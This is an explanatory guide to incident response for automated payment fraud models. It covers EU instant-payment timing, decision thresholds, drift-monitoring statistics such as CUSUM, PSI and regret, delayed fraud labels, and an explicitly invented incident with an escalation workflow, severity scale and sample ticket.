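# Incident Response for Automated Payment Decisions: From Monitoring Alert to Committee Review

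## What does an automated payment system decide, and who is responsible for watching it?

An automated payment decision is a choice by software to approve a payment, decline it, or hold it for human review. Banks, card networks and payment processors (the firms that carry payments between customers, shops and banks) leave many of these choices to statistical models because payments arrive too fast for people to review each one. Incident response is how people respond when the software itself goes wrong, such as when a fraud model starts declining payments from thousands of honest customers. It begins with an alert from a monitoring program and may end weeks later with a review by a committee of senior managers. The model makes each decision in milliseconds, and it keeps running during the hours or days that people may need to stop or change it.

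### From request to settlement

Instant bank transfers in euro are the clearest example because the law sets their timetable. *What are instant payments?*, from the European Central Bank (ECB), defines them as transfers that put money in the payee's account within ten seconds of the payer's order.

Suppose a customer wants to send €50 to a shop. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires her bank to check, before she can authorise the transfer, that the name she typed matches the account number, and to warn her if it does not. She may ignore the warning. The regulation then requires her bank to verify that it can process the payment and that she has the funds, reserve or debit the amount, and send the payment on at once. The shop's bank must credit the shop and confirm within ten seconds of her bank receiving the order. If no confirmation arrives in time, her bank must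 immediately restore her account to its earlier state.

The industry's own rules are slightly tighter. The European Payments Council's *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*, the scheme behind these transfers, allows nine seconds in total for the two banks and the clearing system between them. It applies at all hours, every day, with no maximum amount. The limit runs from the moment the payer authorises the order, according to the Council's slides on its 2025 rules. Every transfer must now carry a timestamp with milliseconds so that banks can tell whether it has timed out, according to the ECB's *Status update on SCT Inst scheme*.

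Settlement is the step at which money passes between the banks. The ECB's *TIPS the European instant payment settlement engine* (2024) describes TIPS as a system that settles payments around the clock in central bank money. This money is the balances that banks hold at the central bank. The ECB's *Settlement of instant payments* (2023) divides the process into two phases. In the conditional phase TIPS validates the message, reserves the money and notifies the payee's bank. Once that bank accepts, TIPS makes the payment irrevocable.

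Checks for fraud, money laundering and sanctions all have to fit around this sequence, but in different ways. A fraud model scores the payment before the bank executes it. Money-laundering checks, which banks traditionally ran overnight, look for patterns across many accounts, such as money being split up and moved through a series of new accounts. Abolfadl (2026) points out in *KONTOGRAPH* that ten-second settlement leaves no time for overnight checks, and his system scores each payment while the payer waits.

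The regulation takes the opposite approach to sanctions screening. Since January 2025, it has barred banks from checking the payer and payee against EU asset-freeze lists during an instant transfer. Banks must instead screen all their customers at least once a day. They can still screen under other sanctions regimes, and money-laundering rules still apply. The lawmakers said that screening each payment flagged a very large number of transfers, most of them harmless, and that banks rejected these payments because staff could not examine the flags within the time limit.

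### How a score becomes a decision

A fraud model uses facts about a payment to give it a score for how suspicious it looks. The inputs to Radar, Stripe's fraud tool, include payment history, the customer's device, location and unusual behaviour, according to the survey *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025). The software then compares the score with a threshold. *A High-Recall Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning Framework for Real-Time Online Banking Transaction Fraud* (2026) describes a system in which the developers fix the threshold while testing the model, and a score above it can halt the payment or trigger extra checks. With two thresholds, a firm can approve payments that score below the lower one, decline those above the upper one, and either hold those in between or ask the customer for more proof. A hold works well for an online order that the shop has not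 yet shipped, but a ten-second transfer leaves an analyst no useful time to review the payment.

Where should the threshold sit? Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, treat the choice as a trade between two costs. Call F the cost of approving a fraudulent payment and D the cost of declining a legitimate one. If a payment has probability p of being fraudulent, approving it costs p × F on average and declining it costs (1 − p) × D. Declining is cheaper whenever

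p > D / (D + F).

If a firm estimates that a missed fraud costs nineteen times as much as a mistaken refusal, it should decline every payment with more than a 5% chance of fraud. About 95 in 100 of the payments just above that threshold are legitimate. Even a model that works properly will therefore routinely produce wrong declines (legitimate payments that the system refuses), and an incident shows up as a change in their number.

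Aldridge and Krawciw add that firms rarely estimate D as carefully as F. Fraud losses appear on a loss statement, whereas the cost of a refused customer is spread out, arrives late and is often left out of the calculation. This is an argument about accounting habits, and they do not measure the size of the effect, but it bears directly on incidents. Label delay, the time between a decision and the evidence that shows whether it was right, is already a problem for approved fraud, because the bank waits for the victim to complain. A wrongly refused customer may pay another way and leave no evidence at all.

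An automated payment system must decide quickly. Abolfadl set his system a budget of 200 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, meaning that 99 payments in 100 must get a decision within that time. He chose this limit himself, and it is one-fiftieth of the ten seconds the law allows. In a test with simulated payments on one machine with a laptop-class processor, the median decision took 2.7 milliseconds, most of it spent fetching account data, and the 99th percentile was about 8 milliseconds. A bank's live network would add delays. For card payments, *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* reports, citing Visa, that the company's system evaluates risk in under 100 milliseconds. Computing speed is evidently not the hard part. But no human can take part in a decision this fast, so people have to control the system as a whole, before or after individual payments.

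### Why a completed instant payment is hard to get back

A bank that has sent money by mistake can issue a recall, but the payee can refuse to return the money. The European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025) gives the payer's bank ten banking business days to issue the recall after a duplicate payment or a technical error, and 13 months in cases of fraud. The payee's bank then has 15 banking business days to answer. It must send a negative answer if the payee does not reply or if it cannot debit the account, for example because the money has already gone.

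*SEPA Credit Transfer Reversal AOS Short Presentation* (2025), from the French banks' standards body CFONB, likewise describes a recall of an ordinary euro transfer as a refund request that can be refused and that involves a good deal of manual work. If the customer never authorised the transfer, EU law requires her bank to refund her by the end of the next business day, and the bank carries the loss while it waits for an answer to the recall.

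A model that wrongly approves payments creates losses in seconds that may take weeks to reverse, if anyone can reverse them. When it wrongly declines a payment, there is no money to recall, but the customer is left with a failed purchase or missed rent, and switching the model off an hour later does not undo that harm.

### Two kinds of alert

The word "alert" has two meanings in a payment firm, and confusing them wastes time. A transaction alert is a warning that one customer's payment looks suspicious. Analysts expect these every day; Abolfadl assumed a team that could handle 200. A system alert is an automatic warning that the decision system itself is behaving abnormally, for example because the share of declined payments has jumped. It concerns thousands of payments at once, and the right response is to examine the system.

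A software fault can look like an ordinary rise in transaction alerts. Abolfadl converted a trained model into a different file format, a routine step before deployment, and ran both versions on 303,129 simulated payments. The average score changed by less than one ten-millionth. But the new version rounded numbers differently, and the alert threshold was so low (0.000398) that the rounding moved 774 payments from below it to above it. Alerts rose 12%, from 6,458 to 7,232. Abolfadl caught the problem in testing and kept the original format. If the converted model had gone live, an analyst would have seen more alerts, but no single case would have suggested a software fault.

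Conversely, a real wave of fraud can produce a flood of transaction alerts from a model that is working properly. Faults can also develop gradually, unlike those caused by a format change. Drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or in how those inputs relate to outcomes, can slowly make decisions less reliable. Someone therefore has to judge whether a system alert is real, how serious the problem is and who must deal with it. This first human judgement is called triage. It normally leads to a ticket, a tracked record of the problem's owner, severity, deadline and history.

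The next steps are containment and recovery. Containment means stopping further harm, whether or not anyone knows the cause. Teams often do this by moving payments to a fallback, which is a simpler process such as fixed rules, an earlier model version or manual review. A kill switch is a prepared way to take the model out of the decision path immediately. Recovery means finding and fixing the cause, returning the system to service and putting right the harm already done. If a team insists on finding the cause before containing the problem, wrong decisions accumulate while it investigates.

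The most important delay here is time-to-action, the time from a system alert to the first human-ordered step that changes what the system does. Acknowledging the alert, opening a ticket, or calling a meeting does not count as such a step.

### The people who watch

The on-call engineer, who is responsible for the software at the time, usually receives a system alert first. Engineers can tell whether servers are responding and whether someone has just released new code, but they are less able to judge whether a higher decline rate is a fault or a correct reaction to an attack. The fraud operations team can judge this better because its analysts, who work through transaction alerts, look at individual payments and hear from the customers who made them.

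The model owner is the person or team responsible for a model's design, use and performance. The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), a consultation draft from India's central bank, also has the owner coordinate work across the model's life. The draft requires the validator, who tests whether the model is fit for its purpose, to be independent of those who build, own or use it. Validators belong to the independent model risk function. Internal audit examines whether the firm's controls, including the validators' work, operate as they should.

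Financial firms call this arrangement the three lines of defence. Model owners form the first line, the independent model risk and validation function the second, and internal audit the third. The Indian draft's version does not include on-call engineers and fraud operations, but they fit most naturally in the first line with the model owner because they run the system from day to day.

The model risk committee sits above them. It is the senior body that approves important models and reviews their failures, and its place in the organisation varies between firms. The Reserve Bank of India's draft would give this work to the board's risk committee, which would approve the deployment of high-risk models and review reports of breaches. Validators could take up to three months after finishing their work to submit a report to the committee. That timetable suits approval and review, but such a committee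 is not designed to respond to a system alert on a Friday evening. The draft separately asks firms for fallback arrangements and kill switches. The model owner is answerable for the model, but the person who first sees an alert, the person who can interpret it and the person with authority to act on it may be three different people.

### An invented example: Friday, 17:40

The firm and all the figures in this example are invented. A payment processor handles 200 payments a second, or 720,000 an hour, with an average value of €50. Its fraud model normally declines 2% of them. At 17:40 on a Friday, one of the model's input data fields changes. The model still returns decisions on time, but it wrongly treats the new values as signs of fraud, and the decline rate rises to 5%. All the additional declined payments are legitimate.

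| Invented example | Before 17:40 | After 17:40 | Wrong declines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of payments declined | 2% | 5% | 3 percentage points |
| Declines per second | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Declines per minute | 240 | 600 | 360 |
| Declines per hour | 14,400 | 36,000 | 21,600 |
| Value declined per hour | €720,000 | €1.8 million | €1.08 million |

This calculation assumes that traffic is constant, that the wrongly declined payments also average €50, and that refused customers don't try again. Customers often do try again, which would raise the number of declines and, if some then pay another way, lower the number of lost purchases. The €1.08 million is the face value of the payments refused in an hour. The processor would lose less than that, since it earns only a fee on each payment. Shops and their customers would bear the rest of the harm.

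## How quickly can monitoring notice that the system is going wrong?

A monitoring program can detect a jump in declined payments within a minute because the firm records each decline as it happens. But fraudulent payments that the model approves may stay hidden for weeks. The firm learns of them only when somebody reports them, often through a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank reverses a disputed card payment.

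| Signal | How soon it can reveal a fault | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and response times | Seconds | A model that answers on time but wrongly |
| Decline and hold rates | A minute in heavy traffic, longer for small groups of customers | Mistakes that leave the overall rate unchanged |
| Distributions of scores and inputs | Minutes to days, depending on how often the firm compares them | Fraud that looks like ordinary payments |
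| Customer complaints | Hours to days | Customers who give up or pay another way |
| Confirmed fraud and chargebacks | Days to months | Wrongly declined payments |

### The first minutes of the invented example

In the invented example, the fault that begins at 17:40 on Friday shows up in the decline rate. Errors and response times would not reveal it, because the model still returns its decisions on time.

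Any decline rate varies a little by chance, so the monitoring program needs a measure of how much variation is normal. The usual one is the standard error. For a rate p measured over n payments, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

The invented firm processes 12,000 payments a minute, so a normal decline rate of 2%, measured over one minute, has a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points. The rise from 2% to 5% is more than twenty standard errors, so anyone looking at the figure at 17:41 could tell that something had changed.

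In a customer segment with only 60 payments a minute, the standard error over one minute is about 1.8 points, so a 3-point rise could easily be chance. The rise equals four standard errors only after about 350 payments, or six minutes. By then the segment would normally have about 7 declines, but with the fault it would have about 17 or 18. Because that count varies by chance, a test set at four standard errors would catch the fault at six minutes only about half the time.

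Such a test also produces false alarms. A healthy segment would reach 18 declines in 350 payments about once in 3,300 tests. If the firm tested 100 segments every six minutes, it would get about seven false alarms a day, and somebody would have to check each one. The real number would probably be higher, because this estimate assumes that payments are independent and that the normal decline rate is constant. Decline rates actually change with the time of day and the mix of shops.

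For this reason, firms often wait for a problem to persist before they send an alert. Suppose the invented firm's rule requires three bad five-minute windows in a row. The windows end at 17:45, 17:50 and 17:55, so the system alert fires at 17:55. By then the model has wrongly declined 5,400 payments worth €270,000. The evidence is clear after one minute, so the rule delays the alert by fourteen minutes.

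Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to monitoring web services, advises against rules that trigger an alert only after a fault has lasted for a set time. The wait is the same however severe the fault is, so under a one-hour rule, a total outage triggers an alert no sooner than a fault that affects 0.2% of requests. A single good reading also restarts the wait, so a service that failed completely for five minutes in every ten would never trigger a ten-minute rule.

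Google sets a monthly allowance of failures and measures how fast a fault uses it up. It suggests paging an engineer if 2% of the allowance is used in one hour and a check of the last five minutes shows that the fault is continuing. A slower loss, such as 10% in three days, leads to a ticket for the next working day. A severe fault reaches the hourly limit within minutes, but a brief one usually ends before reaching it.

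A payment firm can't copy this directly because a declined payment, unlike a failed web request, may be correct. The firm has to count declines above the normal level instead. Both methods are less reliable for small segments. In Google's example, a service receives ten requests an hour, so one failure means a 10% error rate for that hour. Pooling small services makes the rate more stable, but a complete failure of one service may then be too small to notice in the total.

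### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, doesn't need fixed windows. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a fault and updates it with each payment. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the rule as

W(n) = max(0, W(n − 1) + ln(f₁ / f₀)), starting from W(0) = 0.

Here f₁ is the probability of the latest outcome if the fault is present, and f₀ is its probability if the system is healthy. In the invented example, each decline adds ln(0.05/0.02), or 0.92, and each payment the model doesn't decline subtracts 0.03. At the normal 2% decline rate, the total tends to fall, but it can't go below zero. At a 5% decline rate, it climbs by about 0.016 per payment on average. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

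The choice of h sets the trade-off between false alarms and delay. Xie and colleagues illustrate it with a simulated series whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to spot by eye. With h = 2, the detector raised the alarm 60 observations after the shift. With h = 1, it would have detected the shift sooner but also raised a false alarm at observation 112.

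*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a useful guarantee: the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least e to the power h. When false alarms are rare, Xie and colleagues put the average delay at roughly

delay ≈ ln(1/α) / K,

where α is the false-alarm rate per observation and K is the average evidence that each observation adds once the fault is present (0.016 here). Statisticians call K the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

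If the firm accepts at most one false alarm a week in the segment with 60 payments a minute, it needs h = 13.3, and the delay is about 820 payments, or 14 minutes. Accepting only one a year, a reduction by a factor of 52, adds about four minutes, for a delay of about 18 minutes. These figures are cautious because the guarantee is only a minimum, and the firm could probably use a lower threshold.

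A detector that monitors all of the firm's 12,000 payments a minute and is limited to one false alarm a week would need about six seconds to detect the fault. A smaller fault takes much longer to detect because each payment provides less evidence of it. If the decline rate rose only from 2% to 2.2%, a detector tuned to that change would need about 16 minutes on the same traffic. The formula assumes that payments are independent and that the decline rate after the fault is known, but neither is true at a real firm.

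### Comparing scores and inputs with the past

A model's scores and inputs can shift before its decline rate does, for example when many scores rise but remain below the threshold. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) reports a simulation in which a monitor that compared observed with expected behaviour raised an alarm earlier than one that waited for bad outcomes. The researchers built this kind of two-stage drift into the simulation, so the result shows only that early warning is possible.

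The most common measure of such shifts in finance is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the values into groups, such as score bands. If qⱼ is the share of payments in group j when the developers built the model and Pⱼ is the share now, then

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ),

summed over all the groups. It is zero if nothing has changed. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, report the usual rule of thumb from credit scoring, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, describes 0.2 as a typical alert level in financial services and points out that it has no known error rate.

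The invented example shows why that matters. With two groups, declined and not declined, the calculation is

(0.05 − 0.02) × ln(0.05/0.02) + (0.95 − 0.98) × ln(0.95/0.98) ≈ 0.028.

The change is not substantial by the rule of thumb, even though the model is wrongly declining 360 payments a minute. The index would pass 0.25 only if the decline rate reached about 14%.

The rule of thumb ignores sample size. Du Pisanie and colleagues explain that the index value needed to rule out chance falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of groups. With 12,000 payments in two groups, chance alone would push the index above 0.001 less than once in a thousand minutes, so 0.028 is very strong evidence of a change. Significance tests have the opposite problem, because they can flag shifts too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a sample of 100,000 customers in which the share of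 men moves from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects chance (p = 0.15%), but the shift is too small to matter to a lender. A firm therefore has to decide how large a shift matters for each quantity. For a decline rate, that size is far smaller than the rule of thumb suggests.

The index would probably be more useful on the data field that changed at 17:40. If the new values fell into a group that used to be empty, the formula would divide by zero and the index would become infinite. That would draw attention, but a single stray value could also make the index infinite. The index also cannot distinguish a real change in customers from a change in how the firm records them. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that shifts in two inputs can cancel out and leave the average prediction unchanged, so the firm needs to check each input separately.

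### Why missed fraud takes weeks to appear

Customers are the next source of information. Someone whose payment fails knows at once but may not complain, and a victim of fraud may not know about it. Stripe reminds shops that some cardholders do not check their statements every day and that the card issuer might not notify them of a payment.

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that, in a real system, only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days. If fraud missed at 17:40 on Friday were discovered at this pace, the firm would know of about 1% of the affected cards by 18:40 and 30% by Saturday evening.

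Formal labels can take longer to arrive. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a delay of 30 to 180 days for fraud labels. Disputes can arrive up to 540 days after the charge, according to Stripe's *Turning disputes into recovered revenue*. The wait has an upper limit because card issuers set deadlines for chargebacks, as *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes.

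Fraud reports can be a faster substitute. Issuing banks send them to Visa and Mastercard, and shops receive them as early fraud warnings, but according to Shoplazza's *Early Fraud Warning*, a warning may arrive after the dispute. Stripe also predicts which payments will lead to a warning or a fraudulent dispute. These predictions are available sooner, but they come from another model, which can make its own errors.

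Heavier traffic doesn't solve this problem, because it only makes the firm's estimates more precise for things it can already count, such as declines. If a fault made the model approve nearly everything, the fall in declines would be obvious within a minute. But if fraudsters find a kind of payment that the model scores as ordinary, the decline rate, the scores and the inputs may all look normal.

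Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 transactions from a public fraud dataset. He introduced artificial drift and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days before labels arrived, which he calls the blind period. His combined indicators detected the drift in every monitoring window when the inputs had changed, but never when only the relation between inputs and fraud had changed. Better software would not have helped in the second case, because the indicators contained no information that distinguished this drift from no drift. The perfect detection of input changes depends on the drift he chose to introduce, and real drift may be subtler.

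Declined payments may never get a label, because a payment that did not go through cannot lead to a chargeback. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from late labels. If labels arrive late but for a representative set of cases, the firm's estimate of accuracy is only out of date, but if the model's own decisions determine which labels arrive, the estimate is biased and waiting doesn't correct it. A firm can get around this by approving a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise decline, though this will let some extra fraud through.

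### Measuring regret

Even the overall decline rate may not reveal a fault. A retrained model might refuse more good customers in one group and fewer in another, leaving the total unchanged. For such cases, Aldridge and Krawciw propose a drift monitor based on a quantity called regret.

Regret is the extra cost of deciding on an estimate instead of the true value. Suppose the net cost of declining a payment is equally likely to lie anywhere between −2 and +1, where a negative cost means that declining saves money. The average is −0.5, so a firm that knows only the average declines every payment and saves 0.5 per payment. A firm that knew every cost would decline only the two-thirds of payments with a negative cost and save about 0.67 per payment, averaged over all payments. The regret is the difference, about 0.17 per payment.

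Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, from which this example is adapted, proves that regret depends on the covariance between costs and decisions, meaning how they move together. If the best decision were the same at every cost, knowing the cost would be worth nothing and regret would be zero. The more strongly the best decision responds to the cost, the more the firm loses by not knowing it. Her formula is

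Regret = −∫₀¹ [Cov(cₛ, π(cₛ)) / s] ds.

Here π(c) is the best decision at cost c, and cₛ moves from the average cost (s = 0) to the true cost (s = 1). The formula increases the gap between cₛ and the average from zero to its full size, and adds up how far the decision moves against the cost along the way. The negative of the ordinary covariance is easier to calculate and never understates regret, but it can overstate it. In the example it is 0.33, twice the true regret, because it uses the decision at s = 1 for every value of s.

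Aldridge and Krawciw put the costs of a missed fraud and a wrongly declined payment in a table called a cost matrix. In their illustration, a missed fraud costs 1 and a wrong decline costs 0.1, which sets the threshold for declining a payment at a 9.1% chance of fraud.

Suppose the model scores a legitimate payment at 10% and declines it. The expected net cost is 0.1 − 1.1 × 0.10 = −0.01, but the true cost is 0.1. The regret is therefore 0.1 and the surprise, the true cost minus the expected cost, is 0.11, which gives a ratio of 0.91. At a score of 50%, the regret would still be 0.1, but the surprise would be 0.55 and the ratio 0.18. For a wrong decision, this surprise is the covariance term in the monitor, so a falling ratio of regret to covariance means that the model is becoming more confident in its wrong decisions. This ratio is the monitor's main warning signal.

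The monitor was tested on simulated payments in batches of 1,000. After batch 300, a retrained model began wrongly treating membership of one customer segment as a sign of fraud. The segment stood in for a legally protected characteristic, such as ethnicity. The model was adjusted to keep the overall decline rate at 12.5%. The rate of wrong declines for legitimate customers rose from 11% to 25% in the segment and fell from 11% to 5% outside it.

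The overall decline rate and the fraud losses never triggered an alarm in the 200 batches that followed. The ratio fell from 0.769 to 0.745 and triggered an alarm after 13 batches. The average delay across 30 repeated simulations was 18 batches. The monitor detected weaker drift in only 83% of runs, after an average of 65 batches. Raising the alarm threshold from three standard deviations to four increased the average delay for the original drift from 18 to 35 batches.

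These results come entirely from synthetic data with one abrupt change, and Aldridge and Krawciw say that nobody has validated the monitor on production data. The invented firm would process 13 such batches in just over a minute, but the monitor also needs labels showing which payments were fraudulent. Aldridge and Krawciw acknowledge that waiting for chargebacks to provide these labels would take weeks, and they suggest a kill switch based on the model's internal confidence to cover that time. The lack of labels for declined payments seems to me a more serious problem, because the simulation labels every payment, including those the model declined.

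### How a wrong price hides harm to customers

The monitor measures harm using the costs in the firm's cost matrix. If the firm sets the cost of a wrong decline too low, the monitor will underreact when the model declines good customers.

In the simulation, total regret rose by only 3% and never triggered an alarm, partly because the retrained model moved wrong declines from one group to another without adding many. Each wrong decline also counted only a tenth as much as a missed fraud, so fraud losses made up most of the total. The ratio still detected the problem because it responded to the kind of mistake.

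Total regret might not reveal the invented incident, even though the incident adds wrong declines outright. In Aldridge and Krawciw's simulation, the alarm for total regret was set 0.0034 above its normal level of 0.0334. Three extra wrong declines in every 100 payments, each counted as 0.1 of regret, would add 0.003 on average, just short of the trigger. The alarm for the overall decline rate was set only 0.6 percentage points above normal, so a 3-point rise would easily set it off, which makes this simpler measure the better one for this kind of fault.

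A low price on wrong declines also lowers the threshold at which the model declines payments, so the model refuses too many good customers from the day it goes live. A monitor calibrated on that period will treat those excess refusals as normal and detect only departures from that pattern. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore want someone outside the team responsible for the model's accuracy to approve the prices before anyone sets the alarm levels. They also want that review to check whether wrong declines fall more heavily on protected groups, and they want the firm to record price changes separately from model changes.

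## What happens between the alert and the committee's decision?

When the system alert fires at 17:55 on the Friday in the invented example, the model is wrongly declining 360 payments a minute. The firm has to stop these wrongful declines quickly. It also has to find out why they happened and decide whether to keep using the model, which can take weeks.

Most published advice on incident response comes from cybersecurity and from the running of large websites. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST SP 800-61 revision 3). It omits detailed procedures because they change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for a fixed document. It covers only cybersecurity, and defines an incident as an event that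 endangers information or a system "without lawful authority", or that breaks a law or a security policy. In the invented example, a data field changed but nobody attacked anything, so a security team could reasonably conclude that there was no incident.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, counts drift as an incident in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (November 2025). But the framework's response plan is for large language models and the software agents built on them, and its worked examples are mostly attacks. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quotes a July 2025 guide from OWASP, a software security foundation, as saying that no widely accepted definition of an AI incident existed. NIST asks in a set of planning slides whether existing guidance is sufficient for AI incidents.

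A payment firm therefore has to put together its own process. Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), describes a useful role, the incident commander, who coordinates the response and assigns the work.

### The steps in order

The sequence below combines NIST's guidance and Google's practice with the model risk arrangements common in finance. Firms will divide the work differently.

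| Step | Who acts | What they need to know | What they may decide | What starts the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group duplicate alerts | Monitoring program, under rules that engineers wrote | Time, system and model version of each alert | Whether an alert belongs to an event already open | A new event opens |
| Page | Paging software | Urgency of the alert, on-call rota | Whether to call someone now or wait for working hours | The engineer's phone rings |
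| Acknowledge | On-call engineer | The alert and its graph | To take the problem on or pass it to a colleague | The engineer accepts it |
| Triage | On-call engineer and fraud analyst | Recent software releases, changes in inputs, a sample of declined payments | Whether the alert is real and whether to declare an incident | Someone declares an incident |
| Rate severity | Incident commander | Harm per hour, who bears it, whether the firm can reverse it | The severity level | The level sets a deadline and a list of people to call |
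| Create the ticket | Software or on-call engineer | The facts so far | What to record as known, estimated or unknown | The ticket needs an owner |
| Assign | Incident commander | Who is available and who knows the system | Who investigates, who changes the system, who informs others | Each person accepts the task |
| Investigate | Engineers, fraud analysts, model owner | Logs, inputs and scores from before and after the fault | The likely cause and the workable containment steps | The team has an option, or needs help |
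| Escalate | Incident commander | The deadline and the limits of the team's authority | To call in more people or more senior ones | Someone with authority joins |
| Contain | Person with authority over the model's use | Harm per minute, condition of the fallback | To switch to the fallback, restrict the model or leave it running | The figures show that the harm has stopped |
| Write the committee paper | Model owner, with a separate opinion from the validator | Cause, harm, cost of containment, possible remedies | What to recommend | The paper goes on the agenda |
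| Decide | Model risk committee | The paper and the validator's opinion | Whether to repair, restrict, reuse or retire the model | The committee records its decision and conditions |
| Make the approved change | Developers, then validators | The committee's conditions | Whether the change passes its tests | The validator signs off |
| Return to service | Model owner and on-call engineer | Test results, a way to switch back | How fast to send payments to the model | Results stay normal for an agreed period |
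| Close | Incident commander and model owner | Unfinished repairs, refunds and linked records | To close the ticket or keep it open | A date for a later check |

Containment comes late in this table, but a firm can order it at any time after triage begins, even if the ticket is still blank.

### From many alerts to one person

The changed data field raises the decline rate and shifts the scores and the inputs, so three monitors may report it. If the invented firm also watches 100 customer segments, it could get 100 more alerts. Nelson and colleagues recommend software that correlates events from several sources. A simple rule would group all alerts that concern the same model version and begin within fifteen minutes of each other.

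Grouping alerts can hide a separate problem. If fraudsters attacked one shop at 17:50, a broad rule would group the warning about that attack with the larger event, and responders might overlook it. It is safer to silence the repeated pages but keep every alert visible in the record.

Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, tested a narrower safeguard in a laboratory, using simulated school-network security alerts. Their software tied each task to the alert's unique identifier so that a retry could not create a second task, and it processed 100 events without duplicates. It doesn't detect when two different alerts have the same cause.

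An acknowledgement shows only that somebody has seen the page, but it usually stops the software from calling the next person on the rota. If an engineer acknowledges a page and then falls asleep, the firm is therefore worse off than if she had slept through the page and the software had called someone else.

Nelson and colleagues suggest that firms consider creating and assigning tickets automatically for certain alerts. The ticket then exists before triage, with an exact start time. Automatic tickets suit alerts on the overall decline rate better than alerts on small segments, because the segment tests in the invented example would produce about seven false alarms a day, and someone would have to close a ticket for each.

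### Triage and severity

In triage, the engineer looks for a recent release or a change in the inputs while the fraud analyst reads a sample of the declined payments. If the extra declines affect long-standing customers at their usual shops, a fault is more likely than an attack.

Google's team declares an incident if a second team has to help, customers can see the problem, or an hour of concentrated analysis has not solved it. The invented fault meets two of these conditions as soon as the engineer calls the analyst. For a payment firm, the customer condition has to mean declines above the normal level. Google advises declaring early, since closing an unnecessary incident is easier than organising a response hours into a real one.

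The published lists of incident types fit payments poorly. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre tells responders to start by choosing from types such as data exposure, prompt manipulation and misuse of an AI agent. None of these covers a fraud model that refuses honest customers because a field changed. Microsoft warns that when a classification lacks a category for some kind of harm, responders file it under "other" and lose information. A payment firm can avoid this by adding a category for wrong automated decisions. It should also let responders leave the cause blank, because people may not recognise an AI incident when it happens, as Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) points out.

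An incident's severity determines how much attention it gets. Nelson and colleagues list possible factors, including how critical the system is, how badly the incident impairs it, how easily the firm can recover and, if there is an attacker, the attacker's character. The following scale is invented, and a real firm would set its own numbers.

| Level | Sample test (one is enough) | Who joins | Containment decision due |
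|---|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | More than 10,000 payments an hour probably wrongly decided, or fraud losses far above normal | Incident commander, model owner, head of fraud operations, executive on call | 30 minutes after rating |
| 2, high | 1,000 to 10,000 an hour, or one customer group declined at twice its normal rate | Incident commander, model owner, fraud analyst | 2 hours after rating |
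| 3, moderate | 100 to 1,000 an hour, with no group standing out | On-call engineer, model owner | Next working day |
| 4, low | Drift in scores or inputs, with no sign of wrong decisions | Model owner | Next routine review |

The scale uses wrong decisions per hour because a running total understates a new fault. At 17:55 the total was 5,400. If level 1 began at a total of 10,000, the incident would start at level 2 and reach level 1 only at about 18:08. The incident's rate of 21,600 wrong decisions per hour puts it at level 1 from the beginning.

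Counts also understate harm to small groups. If the same fault affected only the segment with 60 payments a minute, it would add 108 wrong declines an hour, enough only for level 3. But that segment's decline rate would be two and a half times its normal level, so the test for customer groups raises the incident to level 2.

For missed fraud, nobody will know the hourly number for weeks, so the commander has to rate the incident by the fraud the fault could be letting through. Microsoft says more generally that a good severity scale can guide judgement but cannot replace it.

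### A ticket for the invented example

At 18:40, an hour after the fault began, the ticket might look like this. Every entry is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident number | INC-0417 |
| Summary | Fraud model is declining 5% of payments; normal is 2% |
| System and model version | Payment fraud model, version 7.2; previous version 7.1 |
| Start of fault | Friday 17:40, from the decline log |
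| History | System alert 17:55; acknowledged 18:02; severity rated 18:25 |
| Affected payments | 720,000 processed since 17:40; 36,000 declined |
| Customer harm so far | About 21,600 declines above normal, worth about €1.08 million; rising by 360 a minute; number of customers unknown |
| Evidence | One input field changed at 17:40; no software release that day; sampled declines include many regular customers at their usual shops |
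| Severity | 1, because the rate exceeds 10,000 an hour |
| Owner | Incident commander on duty |
| Containment status | Not contained. Version 7.1 uses the same field, so going back to it would not help. Engineers propose fixed rules, which do not use the field |
| Deadline | Containment decision by 18:55 |
| Linked records | Model risk finding: not yet open. Compliance case: not yet open |

The firm estimated the harm by subtracting the 14,400 declines it would normally expect in an hour from the 36,000 it counted. It can't yet tell which of the declined payments make up the excess, so it doesn't know which customers to apologise to. The ticket should record how the team reached the figure, because other people will copy the figure into reports for the committee and perhaps for a regulator.

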